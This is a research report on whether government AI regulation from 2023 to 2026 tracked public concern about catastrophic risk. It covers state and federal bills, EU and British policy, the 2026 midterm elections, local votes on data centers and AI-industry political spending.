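A researcher testing whether AI policy follows public opinion has to decide what counts as a policy change before looking at the polls, because the record from 2023 to August 2026 can support opposite conclusions. At least 38 American states had some law on AI by January 2026, on subjects such as transparency and bias, according to Broadband Breakfast's *DOJ Launches Task Force to Challenge State AI Regulations* (2026). By the end of August, only three states had a law on catastrophic risk from frontier AI. Someone could cite the 38 states as proof that governments respond to worried voters, or the 47 without a frontier law as proof that they don't.

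### Coding rules

She should record five things about each measure:

1. The jurisdiction. A national poll is only weak evidence of what Californians want from Sacramento.
2. The level on the policy ladder. A bill that a governor vetoes remains agenda activity, however many votes it won.
3. The harm, which is either catastrophic risk or something else, such as discrimination or deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio or video).
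4. The direction, stricter or looser.
5. The date of decision. This is the day when the last person or body able to block the measure made a choice, not the day when the law takes effect.

Some measures need two entries because one part makes policy stricter and another makes it looser. The draft bill that Representatives Obernolte and Trahan released in June 2026 would have made large developers address and disclose catastrophic risks. It would also have barred states for three years from making or enforcing laws on the development of AI models, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*.

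Legislators also use "catastrophic" for much smaller disasters than pollsters do. Illinois's law covers incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. Someone could want protection from a disaster of that size and still think human extinction absurd, so even laws in the "catastrophic" category correspond only loosely to belief in catastrophe.

### California's two bills

SB 1047 would have required developers of the largest models to submit safety plans to the state attorney general and to be able to shut down models they controlled. The attorney general could have held them liable for harm, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). The legislature passed the bill. Support in competing polls had ranged from 28% to 78%, with 62% in the most balanced one.

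Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) agreed with the bill's author that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe" before acting. But he objected that the bill singled out models by their cost and size, so it would miss small, dangerous ones while imposing strict standards on harmless uses of large ones. He wanted rules based on evidence of what AI systems can do. He also pointed out that he had signed more than a dozen bills on specific, known AI risks in the previous 30 days.

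Those bills show why a count of policy changes should list the harm each one addresses. A count of all AI laws would make September 2024 look like a month of unusually strict policy in California, even though the governor vetoed the bill on catastrophic risk that month.

Californians' views on who should regulate AI also depended on the question. Bold Decision's *August 2024 California Statewide Survey* (2024), which the Chamber of Commerce promoted, found that 51% thought AI policy was best handled at the federal level and 25% at the state level. A month later, in the poll that AIPI wrote with a critic of the bill, 47% said California should take the lead if Congress did not act, and 34% said only the federal government should regulate. Many voters apparently preferred a federal law but would accept a state one if Congress did nothing.

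Congress passed no such law, and exactly a year after the veto, Newsom signed SB 53. The law requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework. It also creates a channel for reporting critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, protects whistleblowers, and lets the attorney general seek civil penalties (California Governor's Office, *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry*, 2025). Legislators had narrowed the bill before it reached him. Their changes included cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and limiting some categories of reportable incident to those that caused harm, according to a California Assembly analysis. Anthropic supported the final bill.

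Newsom's office gave two reasons for the law: an expert report he had requested and the federal government's failure to act. The experts, whose group was formed at the time of the veto, had called for transparency requirements and whistleblower protections in June 2025, according to KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes*.

Public opinion did not clearly indicate which policy to adopt. A Carnegie Endowment survey of Californians (2025) found anxiety about AI, but most respondents also said it was important to the state's economic growth. Someone with both views could have supported SB 53, SB 1047 or neither.

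The timing gives a little support to the view that public concern is a leading indicator of policy. YouGov's national figure for concern about extinction fell from 43% in November 2023 to 36% in late 2024, and Newsom's veto came in between. The figure was 37% in March 2025 and back to 43% by the middle of that year, before he signed SB 53 in September. But the work that led to SB 53 began when concern was near its lowest point, and a national figure is a poor measure of what Californians thought.

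### The ban on state laws

In the spring of 2025 Congress considered a change in the opposite direction, a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI, which the House passed on 22 May as part of a budget bill. A week later, Common Sense Media's *New Poll Reveals Strong Bipartisan Opposition to Proposed Ban* (2025) reported that 59% of voters opposed including the ban in the bill, and that Republicans opposed it by 50% to 31%. Common Sense Media campaigns on children's safety online and was leading a coalition against the ban, so the poll's wording should be read with caution. For example, 81% agreed with an item that included the argument that "we shouldn't force states to sit on the sidelines" for a decade.

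Senators voted 99–1 on 1 July to remove the ban. They had several reasons, and extinction does not appear among those they gave publicly:

- Some Republicans thought their states already had valuable AI rules, and worried that the ban would put popular internet grants at risk, according to Axios (2025).
- Republican opponents also warned of deepfakes, lost jobs and an intrusion on states' rights, as The Markup (2025) reported.
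- Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, who offered the amendment, said that technology companies could exploit "kids, creators, and conservatives", according to MeriTalk.
- Her Democratic co-sponsor, Maria Cantwell, defended state laws on robocalls, deepfakes and self-driving cars in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*.

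Cantwell's statement also mentions opposition from 17 Republican governors and 40 state attorneys general. Senators could have learned from these officials, rather than from a poll, that the ban was unpopular.

Senators agreed with the public less than the margin suggests. Blackburn had earlier accepted a compromise that would have cut the ban to five years and exempted some state laws, Inside Privacy reported. When that deal collapsed, even Ted Cruz, the ban's champion, voted to remove the ban. It is also hard to explain through public opinion why the House and Senate reached opposite results within six weeks. House members voted on a whole budget, while senators got a separate vote on the ban.

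The Senate vote matched majority opinion but changed no policy, because it left state laws as they were. The majority's preference was also easier to satisfy, since it required only that Congress not act. The vote still mattered for catastrophic risk, because a ten-year ban would have obstructed both the frontier AI bill that New York's legislature had passed on 12 June and SB 53, which was moving through California's.

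President Trump then tried to restrain the states without Congress. On 11 December 2025 he signed an order that told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It also told the commerce secretary to identify state laws that conflicted with national policy and withhold some broadband money from states that had them, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Ensures a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

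This order is hard to place on the ladder because it binds federal agencies but, as the law firm Baker Botts points out, does not itself cancel any state law. The most defensible choice is to record it as agenda activity toward looser regulation and add a new entry whenever a court or an agency goes further.

The Justice Department went further in 2026, though not against the frontier laws. In April it joined a suit by Elon Musk's xAI against a Colorado law on discrimination by AI systems, according to the National Law Review's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s ‘Algorithmic Discrimination’ Law* (2026). Sequeira's *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (2026) reported that Colorado had repealed the law by mid-July. In August the department also backed xAI against Minnesota's ban on AI tools that make fake nude images, according to Raw Story's *Trump DOJ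 sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026).

Only 16% of voters in the AI Policy Institute's June 2026 survey would bar states from regulating AI. Half would let states act until Congress passed federal rules, and 20% would let them set their own rules indefinitely. The Senate acted in line with the majority who would allow state regulation, while the executive branch acted against it.

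### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act had the strongest poll result of the three state laws. Beacon Research polled 1,002 registered voters in May 2025 and found 84% in favor and 8% against. Shelter (2025), in *84% of New Yorkers Support RAISE Act; Hochul’s Approval Surges*, added that 64% would be more likely to vote for a candidate who supported it. The article appeared as sponsored content only three days before the legislature passed the bill, so the poll is better evidence of how the bill's backers promoted it than of why legislators had taken it up.

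The law that Governor Kathy Hochul signed on 19 December differed from the bill in the poll. Shelter described a bill under which companies would test for catastrophic risks before release and add safeguards if the tests found serious threats. Hochul first offered to replace it with California's text almost word for word, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025). The final deal dropped a provision that would have stopped companies from releasing unsafe models. Hochul also cut the penalties from $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones to $1 million and $3 million, according to Berman and Oberfield's *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation* (2025). The legislators did win back a requirement to report safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California.

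A researcher would correctly code the result as binding, stricter and about catastrophic risk. But the code for direction doesn't record the size of a change, and the public had supported a larger change than the state made. The same was true in California, where a majority favored SB 1047 but the state enacted the weaker SB 53.

Hochul said she objected to the original bill because it imposed broad duties without being specific enough. She signed the agreed amendments on 27 March 2026, and the amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). In the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025), the bill's sponsors cited the International AI Safety Report, in which experts from 30 countries warn of AI-enabled attacks and of society losing control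 over AI. The sponsors also described heavy lobbying against the bill.

Illinois followed on 6 July 2026, when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315. It covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and will be the first state law to require an independent audit every year. MeriTalk reported that the law takes effect in January 2027, and the audits begin a year later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The House passed the bill 110–0 and the Senate passed it 52–5.

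Pritzker said he was acting because Congress and the president would not (Dougherty, 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*). The House sponsor, Daniel Didech, cited a mass shooting that he said AI had inspired, an attack on a town's water utility, and Anthropic's Mythos model. Support from OpenAI and Anthropic removed one of the usual reasons for a legislator to vote against the bill.

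National opinion in the same weeks favored a law of this kind. AIPI's June survey found that voters preferred compulsory government review of the most capable models to voluntary review by 65% to 22%. But the survey could not have prompted the bill, because an Illinois Senate committee had already heard testimony on it in April.

Newsom's veto message, his office's announcement of SB 53 and the sponsors' announcement of the RAISE Act don't mention polls. Opinion may still have mattered, because politicians seldom admit to following polls. When Hochul signed the RAISE Act, she told voters on X that the federal government did not care about protecting them from AI and that she did, so she evidently expected the law to be popular.

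### The European Union and Britain

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, 19 months before OpenAI released ChatGPT and two years before the American polls of spring 2023. The proposal focused on high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring, lending and policing. Fear of extinction can't have produced the law, because the Commission finished the first draft before the public was asking whether AI might cause extinction.

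Public concern may have affected what legislators later added to the AI Act. During negotiations that continued through 2023, the European Parliament and the member states agreed on duties for general-purpose models, including stricter ones for models that pose "systemic risk". They adopted the act in 2024. These additions are the provisions most closely related to catastrophic risk, and they came after public concern had grown. But they also came after the release of ChatGPT, which plainly did not fit a law organized around particular uses, so legislators had good reason to amend the text regardless of public opinion.

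In 2026 the EU postponed the AI Act's duties on high-risk uses. The Commission had proposed a delay the previous November, saying that the technical standards companies needed to comply were not ready. The postponement mainly concerned harms other than catastrophe, so it is not clear evidence of a retreat from public fears about catastrophe. The duties for general-purpose models had already begun to apply in August 2025. A researcher should therefore record the act and the delay separately, with the act covering both kinds of harm and the delay covering harms other than catastrophe.

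Britain has no law on frontier AI. In July 2024, eight months after the AI Safety Summit, a new government said it would seek legislation on the developers of the most powerful models, but by the end of August 2026 it had not introduced a bill. Companies voluntarily let the government's AI Security Institute test their models, so this report codes Britain at the level of voluntary commitments.

How concerned the British public appears to be about AI depends on the question. In September 2026, 51% preferred a pause, while in 2024, 9% named AI, unprompted, as a likely cause of extinction. Neither result explains why the bill never appeared. Inaction also leaves less evidence than a law, because a law has a signing date and usually comes with stated reasons, while a government can put off a bill for two years without ever formally deciding to.

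### How the count changes with the rule

The first table applies the coding rules to these measures.

| Measure | Decision | Level | Harm | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Adopted 2024 | Binding rule | Both | Stricter |
| California SB 1047 | Vetoed 29 September 2024 | Agenda activity | Catastrophic | Stricter, but failed |
| Federal ban on state AI laws | Senate removed it 1 July 2025 | Agenda activity | Both | Looser, but failed |
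| California SB 53 | Signed 29 September 2025 | Binding rule | Catastrophic | Stricter |
| Federal order against state AI laws | Signed 11 December 2025 | Agenda activity | Both | Looser |
| New York RAISE Act | Signed 19 December 2025 | Binding rule | Catastrophic | Stricter |
| Illinois SB 315 | Signed 6 July 2026 | Binding rule | Catastrophic | Stricter |
| EU delay of high-risk duties | 2026 | Binding rule | Other | Looser |
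| Colorado discrimination law | Repealed by mid-July 2026 | Binding rule | Other | Looser |
| Britain | No bill by end of August 2026 | Voluntary commitments | Catastrophic | No binding change |

The second table shows whether each government moved toward stricter policy on catastrophic risk, under three definitions of a move. The federal government counts as having moved under the first definition because Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026.

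| What counts | California | US federal government | New York and Illinois | EU | Britain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A bill or formal proposal | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | 4 of 5 |
| A binding rule | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No | 3 of 5 |
| A binding rule from a bill first proposed after spring 2023 | Yes | No | Yes | No | No | 2 of 5 |

Depending on the definition they choose, writers can report four successes out of five to show that governments respond to fear of AI, or two to show that they don't. The third definition is the fairest test of the leading-indicator answer, because a bill from 2021 can't have followed a change of opinion in 2023. It is slightly unfair to the EU, whose rules for general-purpose models took shape during the later negotiations. A stricter definition, requiring governments to enact the policies pollsters had described to the public, would also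 exclude California and New York.

The record gives even less support for a link between belief and policy if it includes measures that loosen regulation. A federal bill on catastrophic risk had not become law, but a federal order against state regulation was already in force. If the count covers all AI harms and excludes bills that have not passed, federal policy on AI became looser while large majorities told pollsters they wanted it stricter.

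The totals are weak evidence about governments in general. If three of five governments act, the true rate among all governments in the same position could be anywhere from about 15% to 95%. That range easily includes the starting estimate from earlier research, which is roughly 45% over four years for a measure with 80% support. These five are also a poor sample, because researchers notice places where a well-known bill passed or failed. Massachusetts, for example, has no frontier AI law and seldom comes up. In a June 2026 poll, 59% of voters there said that government should oversee companies whose AI models create serious risks, according to MassINC Polling Group's *Massachusetts voters support state oversight of powerful AI models* (2026).

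### What a comparison of 50 states could show

A researcher could avoid picking cases by hand by comparing all the American states. She would estimate belief in near-term AI catastrophe in each state, score each state's laws, and calculate the correlation between the two. But with only 50 states, she could easily miss a real relationship.

Researchers usually accept a correlation as real if chance alone would produce one at least that large, in either direction, no more than 5% of the time. They also want good power, meaning the probability of detecting a relationship that exists, and 80% is the usual target. The smallest true correlation, r, that meets both standards satisfies

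atanh(r) = (1.96 + 0.84) / √(50 − 3) ≈ 0.41,

which gives r ≈ 0.39. The function atanh stretches correlations onto a scale where their errors follow a normal curve. The 1.96 comes from the 5% limit on false alarms and the 0.84 from the 80% power.

If the true correlation were 0.2, which would still be useful to a forecaster, the study would detect it only about 28% of the time. Detecting it 80% of the time would take 194 states. Belief could therefore have a modest effect even if the study detected no correlation.

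Errors in measuring opinion make a real correlation harder to detect. A national poll of 2,000 people includes about 40 from an average state, which gives a margin of error of about 15 points, and only three or four from Wyoming. Lax and Phillips addressed this with a statistical model that combines many national surveys with census data on each state's population. Even so, if half of the variation in the estimates were error, the true correlation would have to be about 0.55 for the study to have 80% power.

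The formula also assumes that each state has a score on a continuous scale, such as strictness from 0 to 100, but there are only three state laws on frontier AI. If California, New York and Illinois were all in the more worried half of the states, this would prove little, because three states picked at random would all be in that half 12% of the time. If all three were among the ten most worried states, the probability of that happening by chance would be only 0.6%, which sounds like strong evidence.

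But the 0.6% wrongly assumes that the three states decided independently. New York's RAISE Act "harmonizes directly with existing rules", meaning California's, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), and Illinois's legislators modeled their bill on both. If New York and Illinois simply copied California, only one decision was independent, and a state picked at random has a one in five chance of being among the ten most worried.

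All three states also had Democratic governors and legislatures. Liberals have become more worried about extinction than conservatives, so states run by Democrats may have both more worried voters and more regulation of every kind. California is also home to 32 of the 50 leading AI companies, according to Newsom's office. With only three laws, a researcher can't hold party control and the size of the AI industry constant.

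Pollsters have measured opinion on AI in individual states, including California, New York and Massachusetts, but they asked different questions, so their results can't be used to rank the states by how worried voters are. It is unclear whether anyone has estimated AI opinion on one scale for all 50 states and compared the results with the laws each state passed. A better study would follow states over several years and check whether those where belief rose most then passed stricter laws. It would need repeated estimates of belief in every state and more than three states with laws to compare.

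## Tracing how public concern reaches decisions

Concern about AI reached American politicians in 2026 mainly as anger over data centers. Warnings of extinction came largely from people who had worked on AI, and officials had heard some of these warnings years before most voters did. A poll on extinction can help predict a decision only if the officials making that decision know about the public's fear and have a reason to care. They can learn about it from elections, local votes, polls and letters. Lobbyists and insiders also give them reasons to act, which may be unrelated to public opinion.

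### The November elections

Elections can change policy by replacing officeholders or by frightening those who stay. According to Lau and colleagues, in the midterms of 3 November 2026 Democrats won at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173, took a 56–44 majority in the Senate and gained six governorships.

Most of the winners known for campaigning on AI talked about data centers. In Ohio, Sherrod Brown ran an ad calling Senator Jon Husted "the face of data centers" and beat him 50% to 45.1% (FOX 2 Detroit, *How data centers lost in the midterm elections*, 2026). Gina Hinojosa, who unseated the governor of Texas, wanted an immediate moratorium on building data centers. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) lists several House candidates in Wisconsin and Pennsylvania who won with the same approach.

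A few winning candidates emphasized other harms. Annie Andrews, who took a Senate seat in heavily Republican South Carolina, promised to protect children online and keep phones out of schools. Senator Jon Ossoff of Georgia said after winning that tech titans were building bunkers while warning that their own AI could end humanity. That line appeals to resentment of billionaires at least as much as to fear of AI.

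Some observers gave AI much of the credit for the Democrats' victory. Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had lost a House primary in June, told Miller and colleagues that allying with the worst parts of the AI industry was "kryptonite for a campaign". But Democrats won almost everywhere, including nearly every statewide race in Texas, so Hinojosa might well have won without mentioning data centers. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank that opposes most AI regulation, cites an October poll in which less than 1% of the electorate called AI and data centers the most important issue in their vote for Congress.

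A fair test would compare races. Suppose Democrats gained 8 points on average in 20 districts where their candidate campaigned on AI, and 7 points in 20 similar districts where the candidate did not. Campaigning on AI would then seem to be worth one point, not eight. If gains typically differ from district to district by about five points, the margin of error on that one point is

1.96 × √(5²/20 + 5²/20) ≈ 3.1 points,

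so the true effect could be anything from a loss of two points to a gain of four. Even this comparison would probably flatter the issue, because candidates choose to talk about data centers where they already know that voters dislike them.

Politicians may still act on a mistaken reading of an election. In *Mandate Politics* (2006), Lawrence Grossback, David Peterson and James Stimson studied the American elections of 1964, 1980 and 1994, which the press and politicians took as mandates. Members of Congress shifted their votes toward the supposed mandate but soon returned to their usual patterns. Greg Casar, who chairs the House progressives, called the 2026 results an "early tremor of a much bigger AI earthquake". If enough of his colleagues agree, the election could produce AI laws whether or not AI decided any race, though the earlier cases suggest that they would have to act quickly.

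### Local votes on data centers

A ballot measure lets voters make a rule without persuading a legislator. Sources disagree about how many communities did this on 3 November. The best figures are from Bonatesta's (2026) article in the election encyclopedia Ballotpedia, *Voters favored limiting data center development in 40 of 41 local ballot*, which counts 41 measures in ten states, 40 of which went in favor of limits on data centers. *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026), a law firm's briefing in National Law Review, gives the same figures and adds that all 41 had been counted.

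Most of the other totals differ for understandable reasons:

- **A different list.** On election night Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms* reported 45 measures, of which 33 had passed, six were heading that way, one had failed and five had no results yet. It took these from a tracker by the consulting firm Redbud. FOX 2 Detroit's later figure of 44 restrictions is what one would get if all the unfinished counts went the same way. Redbud Consulting's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) includes advisory questions and zoning referendums, but its rules don't fully explain why it has four more measures than Ballotpedia.
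- **A longer period.** Chen (2026), in *Election results 2026*, gives at least 50 measures, with 46 of the 47 decided ones favoring limits. That covers the whole year.
- **Places instead of questions.** WOWO's *Ohio voters reject data center projects in all 18 communities* (2026) counts 18 places in Ohio, while others count 21 measures there. One of the 18, Wilmington, voted on four separate questions, which accounts for the difference.

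Voters approved 27 of the 40 measures. The other 13 results presumably came from places like Wilmington, where voters rejected a proposal that would have allowed data centers. Bonatesta counts only five full bans and twelve partial ones, so The New Republic's headline, *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot All Voted to Ban* (2026), is badly misleading. The one result that pleased the industry came from Harwood, North Dakota, a town of under a thousand people.

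Overall, 77% of voters rejected data center development, according to Capital B's *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026). Officials had good reason to notice, since voters in Piqua, Ohio, banned data centers and also removed three city commissioners, including the mayor, who had approved one for Meta a year earlier.

People disagree about whether these results reflect concern about catastrophe. The reasons voters gave reporters were local. WVXU's *Here’s how every data center-related ballot measure fared in Ohio* (2026) adds secretive local officials to the usual complaints about bills, noise and water. An organizer in Florida told Capital B that developers were choosing Black communities, and called it a matter of environmental justice. Angela Huffman, who campaigned for the ban in Upper Sandusky, Ohio, said she did not oppose AI in general. The text of the measures is also consistent with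 local motives. The most common limit in the Midwest was a cap on power demand, usually 25 megawatts, which would do little to satisfy someone trying to stop superintelligence, because the computers could move to the next county.

Feelings about AI and about data centers went together in the CBS News exit polls, but this doesn't show that people who oppose data centers fear extinction. People who dislike AI may look for reasons to oppose data centers, or people annoyed by data centers may come to dislike AI.

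Politicians can still use the votes for purposes the voters did not have in mind. The Cato Institute notes that Senator Bernie Sanders cited them when calling for a national ban on data centers. Sanders also wants to ban superintelligence. As evidence of what the public wants, though, the 40 results should be grouped with binding rules on other harms, such as laws on deepfakes. The places that voted were also unusual, because more than half the measures began as citizens' petitions, which people are most likely to organize where a developer has already proposed something.

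### What legislators think voters want

Legislators can follow public opinion only if they know what it is. Daniel Butler and David Nickerson tested whether better information changes how they vote in *Can Learning Constituency Opinion Affect How Legislators Vote?* (2011). They surveyed 10,690 people in New Mexico about the governor's spending proposals before a special session in 2008, then sent a random half of the legislators the results for their own districts. Those legislators were much more likely than the rest to vote as their constituents wished.

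Without such help, politicians often misjudge public opinion. David Broockman and Christopher Skovron surveyed 3,765 state politicians for *Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion among Political Elites* (2018) and found that politicians from both parties, but especially Republicans, greatly overestimated how conservative their constituents were on nine issues. One likely cause is that Republican citizens contacted legislators more often than others did.

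Alexander Hertel-Fernandez, Matto Mildenberger and Leah Stokes found similar mistakes among senior congressional staff in *Legislative Staff and Representation in Congress* (2019). Staff who relied more on conservative and business groups for information had more distorted views of what constituents wanted. They also tended to assume that constituents agreed with them. With only about a hundred respondents, the study is better evidence that these errors exist than of how large they are.

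Suppose a poll finds that 65% of a district wants the government to test powerful AI models before release, but its congresswoman hears mostly from companies and believes that only 40% do. She votes against a testing bill, thinking she is representing her district. A forecaster who saw only the poll would have expected her to vote for it.

Giving legislators poll results might not help them judge public opinion. In *Correcting Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion Among American Elected Officials* (2021), Joshua Kalla and Ethan Porter invited 2,346 legislators to look at an online display of their constituents' opinions. Only 11% did, and those who looked were no more accurate about those opinions afterwards.

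This null result is hard to reconcile with the New Mexico result, but the two experiments offered politicians different kinds of information. Butler and Nickerson sent figures on an upcoming vote, about proposals that legislators had little other way to judge. Kalla and Porter offered general information on familiar issues, where politicians probably thought they already knew the answer. A district poll on a named AI bill, delivered in the week of the vote, resembles the New Mexico letters. A national poll on whether AI could destroy humanity is more like Kalla and Porter's display, which nearly nine in ten legislators never opened.

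Nobody seems to have measured what legislators believe their voters think about AI catastrophe. The nearest experiment on AI tested what gets legislators' attention. For *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting* (2023), Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff worked with a nonprofit, The Future Society, to email more than 7,000 state legislators about AI policy. Some emails told a story, some gave expert information, and others mainly described the organization. Stories and expert information both got more legislators to engage with the material, and were about equally effective. Engaging with an email doesn't show how a legislator will vote, but the result shows that an advocacy group can raise AI with legislators directly, without first raising it with the public.

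Politicians also learn what the public cares about from what people say online. *Who Leads? Who Follows?* (2019), by Pablo Barberá and colleagues, compared the topics that members of Congress and the public discussed on Twitter in 2013 and 2014. Even after accounting for news coverage, it found that legislators followed the public's attention more than they led it, and that they followed their own supporters more closely than the public at large. If the same is true of AI, liberals' growing concern about extinction should matter more to Democratic members than the national average does, but it would give Republican members little reason to respond.

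### Campaign money and quiet politics

Business usually gets its way when voters aren't paying attention, according to Pepper Culpepper's *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011). Culpepper studied battles over corporate takeovers in several rich countries. On technical subjects that few voters followed, politicians deferred to managers' expertise and left much of the work to lobbyists and informal committees. Once an issue became prominent, politicians had more to gain from opposing business, and its expertise had less influence.

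The history of AI laws up to August 2026 partly fits this account. California and New York both weakened their frontier AI bills in negotiations that few voters likely followed. In the 2026 campaign, the AI industry tried to influence who would write the next laws.

Two networks of political committees did most of the spending. Leading the Future, which wants light federal rules in place of state ones, raised $125 million from donors including OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026). Its main rival, Public First, wants stricter rules. It has no connection in these accounts with the London pollster of the same name. Public First's political arm had raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic. The fight was therefore largely between two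 groups of AI donors, not between the industry and the public.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Wants | Light federal regulation | Stricter oversight |
| Spent | At least $54 million | More than $63 million, by its own count |
| Congressional candidates who won | 41 of 48, with two races not yet called | 10 of 17 |

These figures come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. Leading the Future looks far more successful, with 85% of its candidates elected against 59%, but it gave much of its support to candidates in safe seats. It lost most of its bigger gambles, according to Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*. The most expensive was in South Carolina, where two committees linked to the network spent $4.8 million on Senator Darline Graham, who lost to Andrews.

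Spending more did not guarantee a win. Public First spent $15 million supporting Bores, who wrote New York's frontier AI law, and Leading the Future spent $8 million opposing him, but he lost. Scott Wiener, who wrote both of California's bills, won a House seat with Public First's help.

Both networks largely stayed out of the general election. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) summarizes an analysis by The Intercept, which found that they spent $50.7 million on primaries and that only 5% of their direct spending went to contested general election races. The Intercept argues that they pulled back when they saw how the public felt about AI and data centers, as Culpepper would predict. But Leading the Future also considered primary money more effective at shaping candidates' views on AI, according to *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing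 Graham* (UA.News). Primaries have fewer voters and less news coverage, so this second explanation fits Culpepper's theory too.

*Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads* (Gold, 2025) reported that Leading the Future's first ad in Texas praised a candidate for promoting "American technology investment" and never mentioned AI directly. Any votes the ad won him are therefore not evidence of voters' views on AI regulation.

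Political spending may secure meetings with officials more reliably than it wins their agreement. In an experiment published in 2016, Kalla and Broockman had a political group request meetings with 191 congressional offices. When the group revealed that the people attending were donors, senior officials were three to four times as likely to take part. But after Leading the Future spent over $2 million on ads for Byron Donalds, now governor-elect of Florida, he publicly supported the kind of state AI rules that its donors oppose.

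The industry can also succeed without persuading a majority. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so the 56 Democrats would need at least four Republicans, and overriding a presidential veto takes two-thirds of both chambers. A company that wants to stop a safety law can therefore focus on a few senators, even if 60% of the public tells pollsters they support the law.

### Warnings from inside the companies

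AI company staff know things that officials can't easily find out, such as how a model behaved in unpublished tests. They can warn governments directly. If officials respond, public belief in catastrophe may follow that policy response rather than prompt it.

The clearest cases came before most Americans were paying attention. In May 2023 the heads of the leading AI companies and hundreds of researchers signed a one-sentence statement comparing the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. Britain held its AI Safety Summit that November. Online searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low through both events, according to *From Catastrophic to Concrete*. Search data are a crude measure of interest, and the release of ChatGPT had given governments their own reasons to worry, but ministers evidently acted before many people were looking the subject up.

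In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter asking for the right to warn the public about dangers without retaliation. That September, a Senate subcommittee held a hearing on what insiders knew, and the witnesses included a former OpenAI researcher and a former OpenAI board member. YouGov's measure of concern about extinction was falling at about that time, so someone forecasting from the polls would have expected Congress to take less interest.

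A hearing puts an issue on the agenda but does not itself change policy, and insiders have had mixed success in winning binding rules. More than 100 current and former employees of AI companies urged Governor Newsom to sign SB 1047, but he vetoed it. The whistleblower protections in SB 53 resemble those requested in the June 2024 letter, but Newsom's expert group had also recommended them, so it is unclear how much the letter contributed.

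Staff can also influence politics through their employers. After the campaign against Bores, OpenAI employees objected so strongly to Brockman's support for Leading the Future that he dropped a planned $25 million donation, NDTV Profit reports. Public polls would not have predicted his decision. The donation would have equaled nearly half of what the network spent on the midterms.

By September 2026 these private and public routes could no longer be separated. Jacob Coxon's resignation post reached lawmakers and voters in the same week, so nobody can say whether a member of Congress who became worried that month was responding to the post itself or to constituents who had read it. Earlier letters are better evidence for telling the routes apart because so few voters noticed them.

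### Whether everyday harms mobilize people better

If the risk of extinction does not move voters, campaigners could seek the same safety rules by talking about something else. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* makes the most detailed case for this. Its lead authors work at the Seismic Foundation, which campaigns on AI risk. The paper argues that officials and lobbyists decide the issues voters care little about, so campaigners must make people care. It argues that talking about extinction is a poor way to do that because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and have experienced nothing comparable.

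The supporting evidence includes a message test on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. In each of 15 questions, respondents saw four messages drawn at random from a set of 18 and picked the most and least compelling. The set had three messages on each of six themes, and the researchers ranked the themes by how often people picked their messages as most or least compelling. Jobs came first, and children also did well. Weapons of mass destruction had modest appeal, and extinction came last. According to the paper's summary, extinction was last in every demographic group, but in the results it ranked fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

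A separate survey in June 2025 covered about 2,000 people in each of five countries: the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. It found 57% concerned about AI's effect on jobs and 60% about its effect on relationships. Among parents, 69% worried about a child forming a romantic relationship with an AI. Concern about AI getting out of control was also around 60% in various polls that the paper cites. Many people therefore worry about extinction too, but the message test suggests that this worry is less likely to make them act.

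That test only ranked messages against each other, so the last of six themes could still have persuaded many people. Respondents said what they found compelling, but nobody checked whether they later signed a petition or called a representative. The test also took place when extinction was a more remote subject, eleven months before the warnings of September 2026.

The 2026 campaign supports the general argument better than the particular ranking. Candidates did talk mostly about nearby harms, and Andrews won with a program built partly around children. But the strongest organized reaction was to data centers. People collected signatures, voted in local referendums and recalled a mayor over them, though they were not among the six themes. The researchers had tested messages about AI's effects on people's work and families. Opponents of a proposed data center, unlike people worried about lost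 jobs or lonely teenagers, have a particular decision to stop, with a date and a local official responsible for it.

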